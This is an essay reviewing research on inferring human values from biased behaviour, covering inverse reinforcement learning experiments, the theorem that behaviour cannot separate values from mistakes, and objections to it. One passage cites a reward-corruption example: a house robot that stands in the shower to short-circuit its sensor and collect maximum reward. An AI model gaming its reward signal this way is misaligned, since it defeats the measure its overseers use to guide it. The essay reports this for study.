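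The table supports that conclusion only for people who do not make random slips. When there is noise, the exact planner often does very badly, presumably because it treats every slip as deliberate. The experiment did not include an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise, which would have been a fairer comparison. Systematic bias was also fairly easy to handle in this test, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square has shown where it is, and a plan that goes there and stays collects most of the reward. Much of the advantage of learning may therefore have come from accounting correctly for noise.

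The other limitations are typical of an early attempt. The mazes were simple, no real people took part, and the system needed thousands of complete policies from each simulated person.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Shah and colleagues also ran the second version without its near-optimal start, leaving planner and rewards free to compensate for each other. The inferred rewards were nearly worthless, and planning for them collected 2.6% of what was possible. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed where they were, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which had recovered 98.1% of the reward, predicted only 25.7%, not much better than guessing among the five available moves. (Often several moves are equally good, which holds down everyone's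 accuracy.)

This is, or is very close to, misspecification, where the true explanation of the data is not among those the model can consider. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier warning about it by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys the task predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets the details of the plan slightly wrong and mispredicts just two days, it scores worse than the model that has the person's values completely wrong.

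So a system that selects models by their predictive accuracy may favour a model with the wrong values, and favour it more strongly the longer the person has to work before reaching the goal. The mistake shows up if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person will take it while the model predicts another day of boring work. Testing predictions in new situations would catch this mistake, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it would not catch all of them. They imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The assumption that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many situations, but it may still be false.

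### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Shah and colleagues could not say how much a system would gain from a perfect model of someone's biases, because their network never modeled them perfectly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this gain by telling the system the exact bias.

They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the most a person can expect by adding an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever situation comes next:

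V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and the sum runs over the possible next situations. Changing different parts of the equation models different biases. Replacing the maximum with a softmax makes choices noisy. Distorting P models someone who overestimates their control over events, or who expects good outcomes more often than they happen. Distorting R can make losses count for more than gains. Replacing the sum of present and future reward with whichever is larger models someone who cares only about the most intense moment of an experience. Lowering γ, or looking only a few steps ahead, makes the person short-sighted. With hyperbolic discounting, this makes eight biases, each with an adjustable strength.

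Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in small random problems with 64 possible reward functions, and used exact Bayesian inference to infer which one each person had. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A uniform prior over 64 reward functions gives the true one a probability of 1/64, but an observer with the wrong model can become confident in a false one and give the true one a much lower probability.

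In one of their grids, for example, a large reward lies far away and a smaller one is nearby. A short-sighted person goes to the smaller reward because they do not look far enough ahead to consider the larger one. A noisily rational person would go there only if the two were worth nearly the same, so an observer who assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the rewards are nearly equal in value.

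An observer who knew the bias exactly did much better, often better than if the person had been rational. Given enough data, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their rewards than rational behaviour did.

Another of Chan and colleagues' grids shows why. The far reward is worth 4, and the near square is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person makes the long detour to the far reward in both cases. A short-sighted person goes to the near square only if it is worth 1, so we can learn whether it is worth anything only from the short-sighted person's route.

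Mutual information expresses this as a number:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the person's policy, and H(R | π) is the uncertainty afterwards. If the two possibilities for the near square are equally likely, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. Seeing the rational person's policy removes none of it, while seeing the short-sighted person's policy removes all of it. If the short-sighted person took the wrong route one time in ten, a single trip would still provide about half a bit of information.

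Random errors in a person's choices can reveal how strong their preferences are. Suppose someone likes coffee more than tea, by either one unit or two. A rational person always chooses coffee, so their choices never reveal the size of the gap. A softmax chooser with α = 1 picks tea 27% of the time if the gap is one unit and 12% if it is two. Chan and colleagues prove that an observer who knows such a person's exact choice probabilities can recover the reward completely. Estimating those probabilities takes a long record of choices, though. In the coffee example, a single choice gives only about 0.03 bits of information about the gap.

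The effect also appeared in a driving simulation in which a car had to merge between two others. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed, which takes two bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the group's behaviour overall revealed about one bit.

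The smoker may be more informative than expected for the same reason. A person immune to temptation would turn down a cigarette whether they found smoking mildly pleasant or unpleasant. But we only benefit if we know how strong the temptation is, and in these simulations the observer knew because Chan and colleagues had chosen it. They used simulated people because they had no independent way to find out what real people want. The results offer some encouragement for practical use, since an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality, as did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

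### How much does a small error in the human model matter?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether the values inferred from a nearly correct model are also nearly correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one.

The pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions and any model of the person, there could be a real person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing only the probabilities of the actions in the data. They consider this case too contrived to expect in practice.

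Their optimistic result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (error in the human model)

The error in the human model is the average difference, measured by KL divergence, between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c comes from a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less appealing, raising it further must not make the action more appealing again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should not send them back to vanilla. When the condition holds, halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

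Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on behaviour from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But they only had to infer the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than what someone wants from their life.

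Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when there are usually many, and compare reward functions by numerical distance. Multiplying any reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are numerically almost identical, but whatever one ranks best the other ranks worst. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that compares how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are nearly unrelated.

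They prove that, by this measure, even the tiniest error in the assumed discount factor, or about which actions lead to which outcomes, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. For example, an activity might give a reward of −990 today and 1,000 tomorrow. An observer who thinks the person multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.99 values this at −990 + 990 = 0, so the observer cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether their reward function includes it. If the true factor is 0.98, the activity is worth −10, which is enough to reverse a preference worth 5. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the discount factor would do the same.

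An error about the level of noise, on the other hand, is harmless. Choosing the worse option 27% of the time could mean a gap of one unit with α = 1 or a third of a unit with α = 3, and the ranking is the same in both cases. (This would not be much comfort to a system that had to weigh the choice against a statement, since α determines how much each choice counts as evidence.)

The two papers do not really contradict each other, because they consider different ranges of reward functions. Skalse and Abate ask what can be guaranteed for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous sums that nearly cancel. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, and in their experiments they infer only a single number, so such sums cannot arise. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still included.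 An error in the human model is therefore less dangerous when we already know roughly what form a person's values take. It is plausible that we know this when the task is landing a spacecraft, but much less plausible when it is deciding whether a smoker values cigarettes.

### Learning biases since 2025

Later work has mostly stopped trying to learn an arbitrary planner. It takes a specific theory of human error from psychology and learns only that theory's parameters. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for limited attention. Its simulated driver forms a simplified picture of the road and plans perfectly within it. The driver tends to choose pictures that lead to good plans and contain few objects, but may also habitually ignore some kind of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern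 California might overlook ice.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not reproduce the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice, even when Banerjee and colleagues let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust both noise and discounting. The best fit was still more erratic than the driver, and it mostly visited one ice patch, while the driver visited two about equally. The researchers' own method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes from real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

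In a simpler test, the method was worse at detecting whether drivers tended to ignore parked cars. Hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to parked cars almost regardless of their habits, so their behaviour gave little evidence of those habits. The method also assumes that the observer already knows the rewards. It corresponds to the first half of Shah and colleagues' known-rewards version, and inferring rewards and attention together remains to be done.

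*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) infers rewards from two kinds of demonstration. People first show the robot a task without guidance, then show it again after the robot directs their attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear. The method fits one reward function to both sets of demonstrations, but a separate level of reliability for each feature in each set. It can then treat a person's apparent indifference to a feature as an oversight. This assumes that directing someone's attention changes how reliably they act on their values, but not the values themselves.

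### Do language models already know our biases?

A language model used as a ready-made planner may overestimate how rational people are, even though it was trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested 2024 models on 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had data from human subjects. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule.

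Part of this gap arises because the model gave one answer per problem, as the rule does, while the human figures were the proportions of people choosing each gamble. Still, GPT-4o's predictions correlated only moderately with people's choices (0.61). When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the human subjects had chosen.

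The language models did better at inferring preferences from choices, at least when judged by their agreement with people. Liu and colleagues described 47 choices between bundles of sweets and asked which ones showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. But people's ranking was almost identical to that of a model that assumes rational choice. We apparently expect people to be more rational than they are, and the language models' rankings reflect the same assumption. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that scores a system by its agreement with onlookers, as Evans and colleagues did with the walker and the donuts.

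Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering are more rational than those that do not, and that they maximise expected gains by default. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) finds that models make several of the same errors as people, but to a different degree. For instance, when forecasting demand in a stable market, they overreacted to recent figures, but less than people do.

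Models are not always too rational, however. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models discount the future more steeply than people do, though their choices between gambles are more consistent. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. Most of this newer evidence concerns what the models themselves choose. A model could choose rationally and still predict other people's mistakes accurately, so such studies cannot settle whether a current model would plan well for someone else.

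Training on human choices can improve the predictions. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model trained on data from the same gambles predicted people's choices about as well as purpose-built models. But when researchers call it a bias to choose the option with the lower average payout, they are assuming that the subjects want as much money as possible on average. Someone who takes a sure $5 over a coin toss for $12 may have misjudged the odds or may dislike risk, and a model trained to predict the choice would learn the same thing in both cases.

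## Why can behaviour alone not show which acts are mistakes?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty of telling mistakes from preferences by assuming away all the others. In his "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. A smoker's table would include what they would do if the price of cigarettes doubled and what they would tell their doctor. Even with all this information, Christiano considers the problem wide open.

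### Why better prediction only leads to imitation

Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Here the table's predictions are already perfect, so a system that follows it will do exactly what the person would have done. That is useful if the aim is to drive as well as a good driver, but an assistant that follows the smoker's table will buy the cigarettes.

To do better than the person, the system has to know which entries in the table to depart from, and that depends on the error model. Suppose the smoker also eats a large lunch every day. If the error model includes a temptation to smoke, the system drops the cigarettes and keeps the lunches. If it instead includes a temptation to eat, the system keeps the cigarettes and drops the lunches. With suitable rewards, both models reproduce the table perfectly, so we can't choose between them by testing their accuracy.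 This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

Christiano doubts that anyone can write down a model of human error. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and a full account of how they depart from rationality may be no easier to write than a full account of their behaviour. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants an assistant to pursue for them. Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he does not expect them to work for designing a city.

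### Every set of values fits every way of behaving

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* formally proves that this worry is justified. The observer again knows the person's policy π exactly, so they would learn nothing by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

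The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could not produce that behaviour under any reward function.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given some values is a sum over planners:

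P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum cannot be calculated without a prior P(p) over planners, and that prior cannot be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's point that conclusions about what ought to be do not follow from facts about what is.

Suppose a smoker faces only one situation, being offered a cigarette, and always smokes rather than abstains. If we ignore how strong preferences are, there are three possible reward functions, which put smoking first, put abstaining first or rank them equally. A planner assigns an action to each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing the smoker smoke eliminates the 12 pairs that predict abstaining. Each reward function appears in four of the remaining 12 pairs, so an observer who started with equal weight on all 24 has learned nothing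 about what the smoker values.

With some numbers filled in, five of the compatible pairs are:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Tempted | 0 | 1 | Adds 1.5 to smoking, then takes the higher |
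| Tempted, reversed | 0 | −1 | Flips both signs, adds 1.5 to smoking, then takes the higher |

An assistant should buy cigarettes for the content and reversed smokers, and should help the tempted and contrary smokers quit. It has no reason to do anything for the empty smoker.

When many reward functions explain a rational person's route through one maze, observing the person in other mazes can narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains after any number of mazes, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every situation, and the planner that ignores the reward reproduces all of it.

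*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single, ordinary kind of bias is enough to keep behaviour from revealing which acts are mistakes, even without such absurd planners. The paper's simulated user repeatedly chooses among options, learns from the results, and misperceives some of them in a fixed way. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose a smoker is trying out remedies for cravings. One remedy works 20% of the time, but the smoker counts half of its failures as successes, so it appears to work 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time. An unbiased smoker whose remedy really works 60% of the time would behave in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the other remedies' success rates are shifted in the same way, and the two smokers start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, the probabilities of their choices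 will always be identical. Watching those choices therefore never gives an observer any evidence about which smoker is the biased one. An observer who could check whether the remedies worked would do better, so this result, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's, depends on how little the observer sees.

### How bad could a wrong guess be?

An assistant that does not know what someone values might still look for a cautious course of action that could not turn out too badly. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the reward the person could have had and the reward they get:

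Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect to bring about under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could. If R could be anything, then for every π:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Every policy's maximum regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Suppose the assistant decides whether the smoker smokes, and the rewards for the two actions could be as far apart as 1 and −1. Whether the assistant buys cigarettes or refuses to, its regret could be as high as 2. Tossing a coin lowers the maximum regret to 1, and no policy does better.

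The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved this for AI systems whose reward signal may be wrong. In its example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and gives the robot the maximum reward. If the robot has no information about which signals are faulty, it cannot conclude that it should leave the shower and bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that that paper's regret theorem added little to this earlier result.

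Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since it allows any relation between signal and truth. It also describes only the worst case, so someone who is 99% sure that the smoker wants to quit has no reason to decide by tossing a coin. But the bound shows that this confidence must come from something other than the behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that the simplest pair compatible with a person's behaviour would not be even roughly the right one. We might hope it would be, because scientists routinely deal with a similar problem by favouring simplicity. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose a simple one.

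Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a million sevens is simple because a very short program can print it. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it.

The problem comes from three pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. In (p_π, 0), the person values nothing and follows the policy by rote. In (p_g, R_π), a greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. In (−p_g, −R_π), the person hates everything they do and always does what they hate most. For the smoker, these are the empty, content and contrary explanations.

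The argument that all three are simple starts with the simplest compatible pair and the program that writes it out. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns this into a program that writes out the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the empty pair, the program attaches a reward of 0. For the greedy pair, it adds a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy, and the rule "take the action with the highest reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of any kind, however complicated the person is, because the extra lines stay the same. If the smoker's policy takes a billion bits to write out, the empty pair takes a billion and a few more.

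A similar argument applies to the sensible pair (p, R), which matches our judgements about the person's values and mistakes. The planner −p flips the sign of every reward before applying p. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the same behaviour. So (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), since they differ only by a pair of minus signs. Shah and colleagues had to rule out a special case of this in their mazes.

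Measuring simplicity differently does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time to program length, but following a policy by rote takes no longer than running the policy itself. If only the reward function has to be simple, the empty pair is simplest, because no reward function is simpler than one that is 0 everywhere, and the greedy pair is simplest if only the planner has to be. We could exclude all three pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. But a pair could then describe the smoker as acting by rote before noon and greedily afterwards, and mixtures like this can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

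### What the proofs leave open

These results depend on the choice of programming language. A contrived language could write the sensible pair as the single symbol "0" and need pages to write any other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that operations like "apply" and "negate" are short. That seems fair, but what makes a language reasonable is an unsolved problem.

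The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, but not that they are likely. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the sensible pair were the shortest by 20 bits, a simplicity prior would therefore make it far more likely than any of the degenerate pairs.

The argument that simplicity leads us astray also requires the sensible pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. One is that any sensible account of a person's mistakes has to be very detailed. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account would have to specify how strongly each person anchors,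 and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the opposing argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate values from errors and have not found one.

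A reviewer complained that a draft of the paper assumed without justification that the sensible pair was complex, but later accepted the explanation given in reply. Disagreements between people are probably the best of this evidence, but they are more directly relevant to whether observation can settle what counts as a mistake than to the length of any program.

The result about (−p, −R) does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

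### What if the smoker says "I want to quit"?

What the smoker says may seem like obvious evidence that would make the problem easier, so we now include it. The smoker's policy gains a second situation, in which a doctor asks about the habit and the smoker can say "I want to quit" or say nothing. The smoker smokes when offered a cigarette and tells the doctor "I want to quit".

The tempted explanation still fits if the smoker values abstaining, tells the truth, and gives in when a cigarette is available. A version of the content explanation also fits, in which the smoker values both smoking and the doctor's approval and is completely rational about getting them, so neither the cigarette nor the statement is a mistake. The smoker might also value smoking but make the statement because of a sincere, false belief about themselves, in which case the statement is the mistake.

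The theorem holds unchanged, because saying something is also an action. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces both the smoking and the sentence. The degenerate pairs can also account for the sentence with almost no added complexity.

Using people's statements as further evidence does not solve this problem by itself. A commenter on a discussion of the theorem proposed that inferred values should also be consistent with remarks such as "my reward function is not empty". Armstrong replied that such a remark is another speech act, and we still have to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. *Normative assumptions*, a later essay on the same problem, considers training a system to recognise lies from a labelled database. The labels would be people's judgements about which statements were true, so the system would still rely on what people say.

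*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to archives of any length. Suppose two worlds would produce the same archive, including messages and reports of feelings, but a different action is right in each. Any procedure that uses only the archive chooses actions with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

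According to the paper, we could use reliable declarations of preference to tell the worlds apart. For the smoker, we would have to assume that "I want to quit" is reliable. That assumption alone would settle whether smoking is a mistake.

### Might the sensible explanation be the simplest?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the argument from complexity. He accepts that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy and that the sensible pair is very complicated. But he argues that the policy is also very complicated, because it comes from a messy brain in a varied world. In his view, the argument works only if the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

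Kokotajlo points out that if people really do have values and pursue them in a biased way, the shortest program that computes the smoker's behaviour might be one that starts from the smoker's values and biases and works out what follows. In that case, building a degenerate pair would mean writing that program first and then adding a few lines to hide it, so a search for the simplest explanation would reach the sensible pair first.

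Armstrong replies that the sensible pair has to produce more than the policy, because it also implies a detailed record of how far each action falls short of the person's values. The degenerate pairs imply only a trivial record, in which the person is always perfect or always as bad as possible. He compares the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into one picture should be smaller than a file that unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one, unless the second is easy to get from the first.

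Kokotajlo objects that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the person's values and biases, recording the mistakes adds almost nothing to its length. He seems to be right. Armstrong accepts that a simple way to derive the mistakes from the policy could exist, but he counts nobody having found one as evidence against it, so the conjecture remains unproven.

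Another reason to doubt that the sensible pair is the simplest is that people may not have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. Another commenter thinks it would be astonishing if they "actually" had one. If they do not, the shortest program for their behaviour will not contain one. Kokotajlo similarly suspects that the simplest account of a person will have many components, and that people will argue on philosophical grounds about which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on. He disputes the argument but suspects that its conclusion is true.

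### Does the argument also undermine physics?

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as we explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also allows degenerate explanations. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law stating that the whole history of the universe then happens, or they could contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are about as simple as the history itself.

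A degenerate explanation of this kind would be useless for working out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the void explanation would imply that history would have gone on exactly as it did even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Yet most of us think that favouring simpler explanations can, in principle, lead us to the laws of physics. Kokotajlo argues that if it can, the same reasoning should not convince us that favouring simplicity fails for preferences.

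The comparison with physics fails in some respects. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two physical theories make identical predictions about everything, it makes no practical difference which one we use. With preferences, the choice matters because the assistant acts on the reward function without the person's planner. Kokotajlo can reply that physicists also want to answer "what if" questions, and the degenerate laws give wrong answers to those.

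A commenter pointed out a difference that looks stronger. The laws of physics repeatedly turn one state of the world into the next, so history contains a huge number of examples of the same laws at work on different states. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, so each person provides only one example. We never see the smoker's biases at work on a different set of values. Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards supplied the missing examples, but it needed someone to know the rewards beforehand.

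Kokotajlo suggests that if we could not use simplicity to choose between (p, R) and the reversed pair (−p, −R), simplicity would be useless everywhere, since anyone can add a twist to a theory and then cancel it. Such a twist usually makes a theory longer, but reversing the pair need not, because "take the lowest" is no longer than "take the highest", and a list of penalties need be no longer than a list of rewards. Physics also has twists that add no length. We could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, and if we did so consistently, every prediction would be the same and nobody would be worse off. But an assistant that reversed the smoker's values in the same way would buy the cigarettes.

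### The donor who talks about the poor

Kokotajlo also gives a case in which we do seem to infer preferences by looking for the simplest explanation. Someone professes deep concern for the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. They may want the poor to be better off, with a series of separate excuses and blind spots explaining the rest, or they may want other people, and themselves, to believe that they care. Both explanations fit the donor's behaviour, but the second is much simpler. If that is why we conclude that the donor does not really care, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer a preference. Kokotajlo recognises that one case cannot prove a general rule.

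The case is convincing partly because both explanations are already sensible. Nobody considers that the donor values making exactly these donations for their own sake, or hates approval and is extremely bad at avoiding it. We ignore those possibilities because we already have views about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail. Once we have used those views to narrow the list to two, simplicity can help us choose between them, which is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that simplicity is not enough on its own.

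Preferring the simplest explanation can also be harsh. If someone smokes at every opportunity but tells the doctor they want to quit, the simplest explanation is that they only want to please the doctor, because it doesn't involve temptation. That may be correct for some smokers. But the behaviour of a person who struggles with a habit usually takes longer to explain than that of a person who doesn't, and this is a poor reason to decide that the struggle isn't real.

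### Would a few obvious assumptions be enough?

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* sets out the theorem informally. One commenter was not very concerned by it. They had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed to them enough to reject the idea that they always do what they least want. They thought a reasonable set of such examples might also reject most of the other absurd explanations.

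Armstrong agrees that it is easy to rule out any particular reward function. But he argues that many wrong ones would remain, including many simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right one by hand. The commenter thinks that a modest number of constraints might leave mostly harmless reward functions. Neither had a worked-out set of constraints to test, so the exchange does not settle how many we need.

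Another commenter proposed requiring that the person be much better than chance at getting what they value. This would exclude the contrary smoker, but it could fail for people who do not foresee the consequences of their actions. If our actions were making a dystopia more likely, a system with this rule might infer that we wanted it.

One could also try to narrow things down with experiments. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, considers someone bidding for chocolate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they bid $3 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls sweet, and $2 for dark, which the auctioneer calls sour. Either bid rises by a dollar if they have just heard a high random number and falls by a dollar after a low one.

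The random number might bias the bidder, or the bidder might enjoy naming prices close to a number they have just heard. They might prefer milk chocolate, or they might prefer dark by a dollar but bid a dollar more in response to the word "sweet" and a dollar less in response to "sour". That response could be a bias or a real change in how much they enjoy the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the number's effect with the three explanations of the prices gives six possibilities, all of which produce the same bids.

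We could let the bidder choose the random number. Someone who enjoys matching it should pick a low number, so that they can match it with a low bid, while someone who knows they are biased might pick the price they think is right. But Armstrong points out that telling the two apart this way relies on assumptions about people, such as that they want money and are fairly good at getting it. Without those assumptions, we could explain the second bidder as a rational person who likes choosing accurate numbers. Similarly, the gym class that nobody could cancel separated two explanations only because the observer already knew how the person discounted the future.

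Looking inside the person might help more than observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her. If we could read her program, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, which would fairly clearly suggest that she wants the money. Or we might find that she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is low, which would suggest that she wants him to win. But the quantities in a brain are not labelled, so we would need some other way to know that the one we had found was her estimate of her chance of winning.

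Sometimes even a complete and well-labelled program does not show what a machine values. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, and then presses another. We could say that it values pressing the first button and the switch overrides that value, that it values pressing the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it values. All three descriptions fit, even though we know everything about how the machine works.

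People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Almost everyone would call the effect of a random number on a price a bias rather than a value. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An example would be the assumption that a smoker's stated regret is accurate.

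They hope that a few such assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably get much closer than the alternatives.

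## By what standards is a choice judged a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, but their proof does not determine which one to use. Economists had long argued about this, because a government that taxes cigarettes or sets a default pension contribution also has to decide whether people's choices serve their interests. Five standards have the most support, and applying them to the same person often leads to different judgments.

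### Choices stand unless they conflict

The most cautious standard never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. They hold that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, so an analyst need not guess at anyone's "true" preferences.

They describe each choice situation by a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, a circumstance that may affect the choice but should not affect what is best for the person. Examples are the time of choosing, the default option, or a number the person has just heard. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose. Then x ranks above y, written x P* y, if:

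y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G such that X contains both x and y

G is the collection of situations the analyst accepts as evidence. When choices are consistent, P* matches ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles if G includes choices from every finite set of options. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs.

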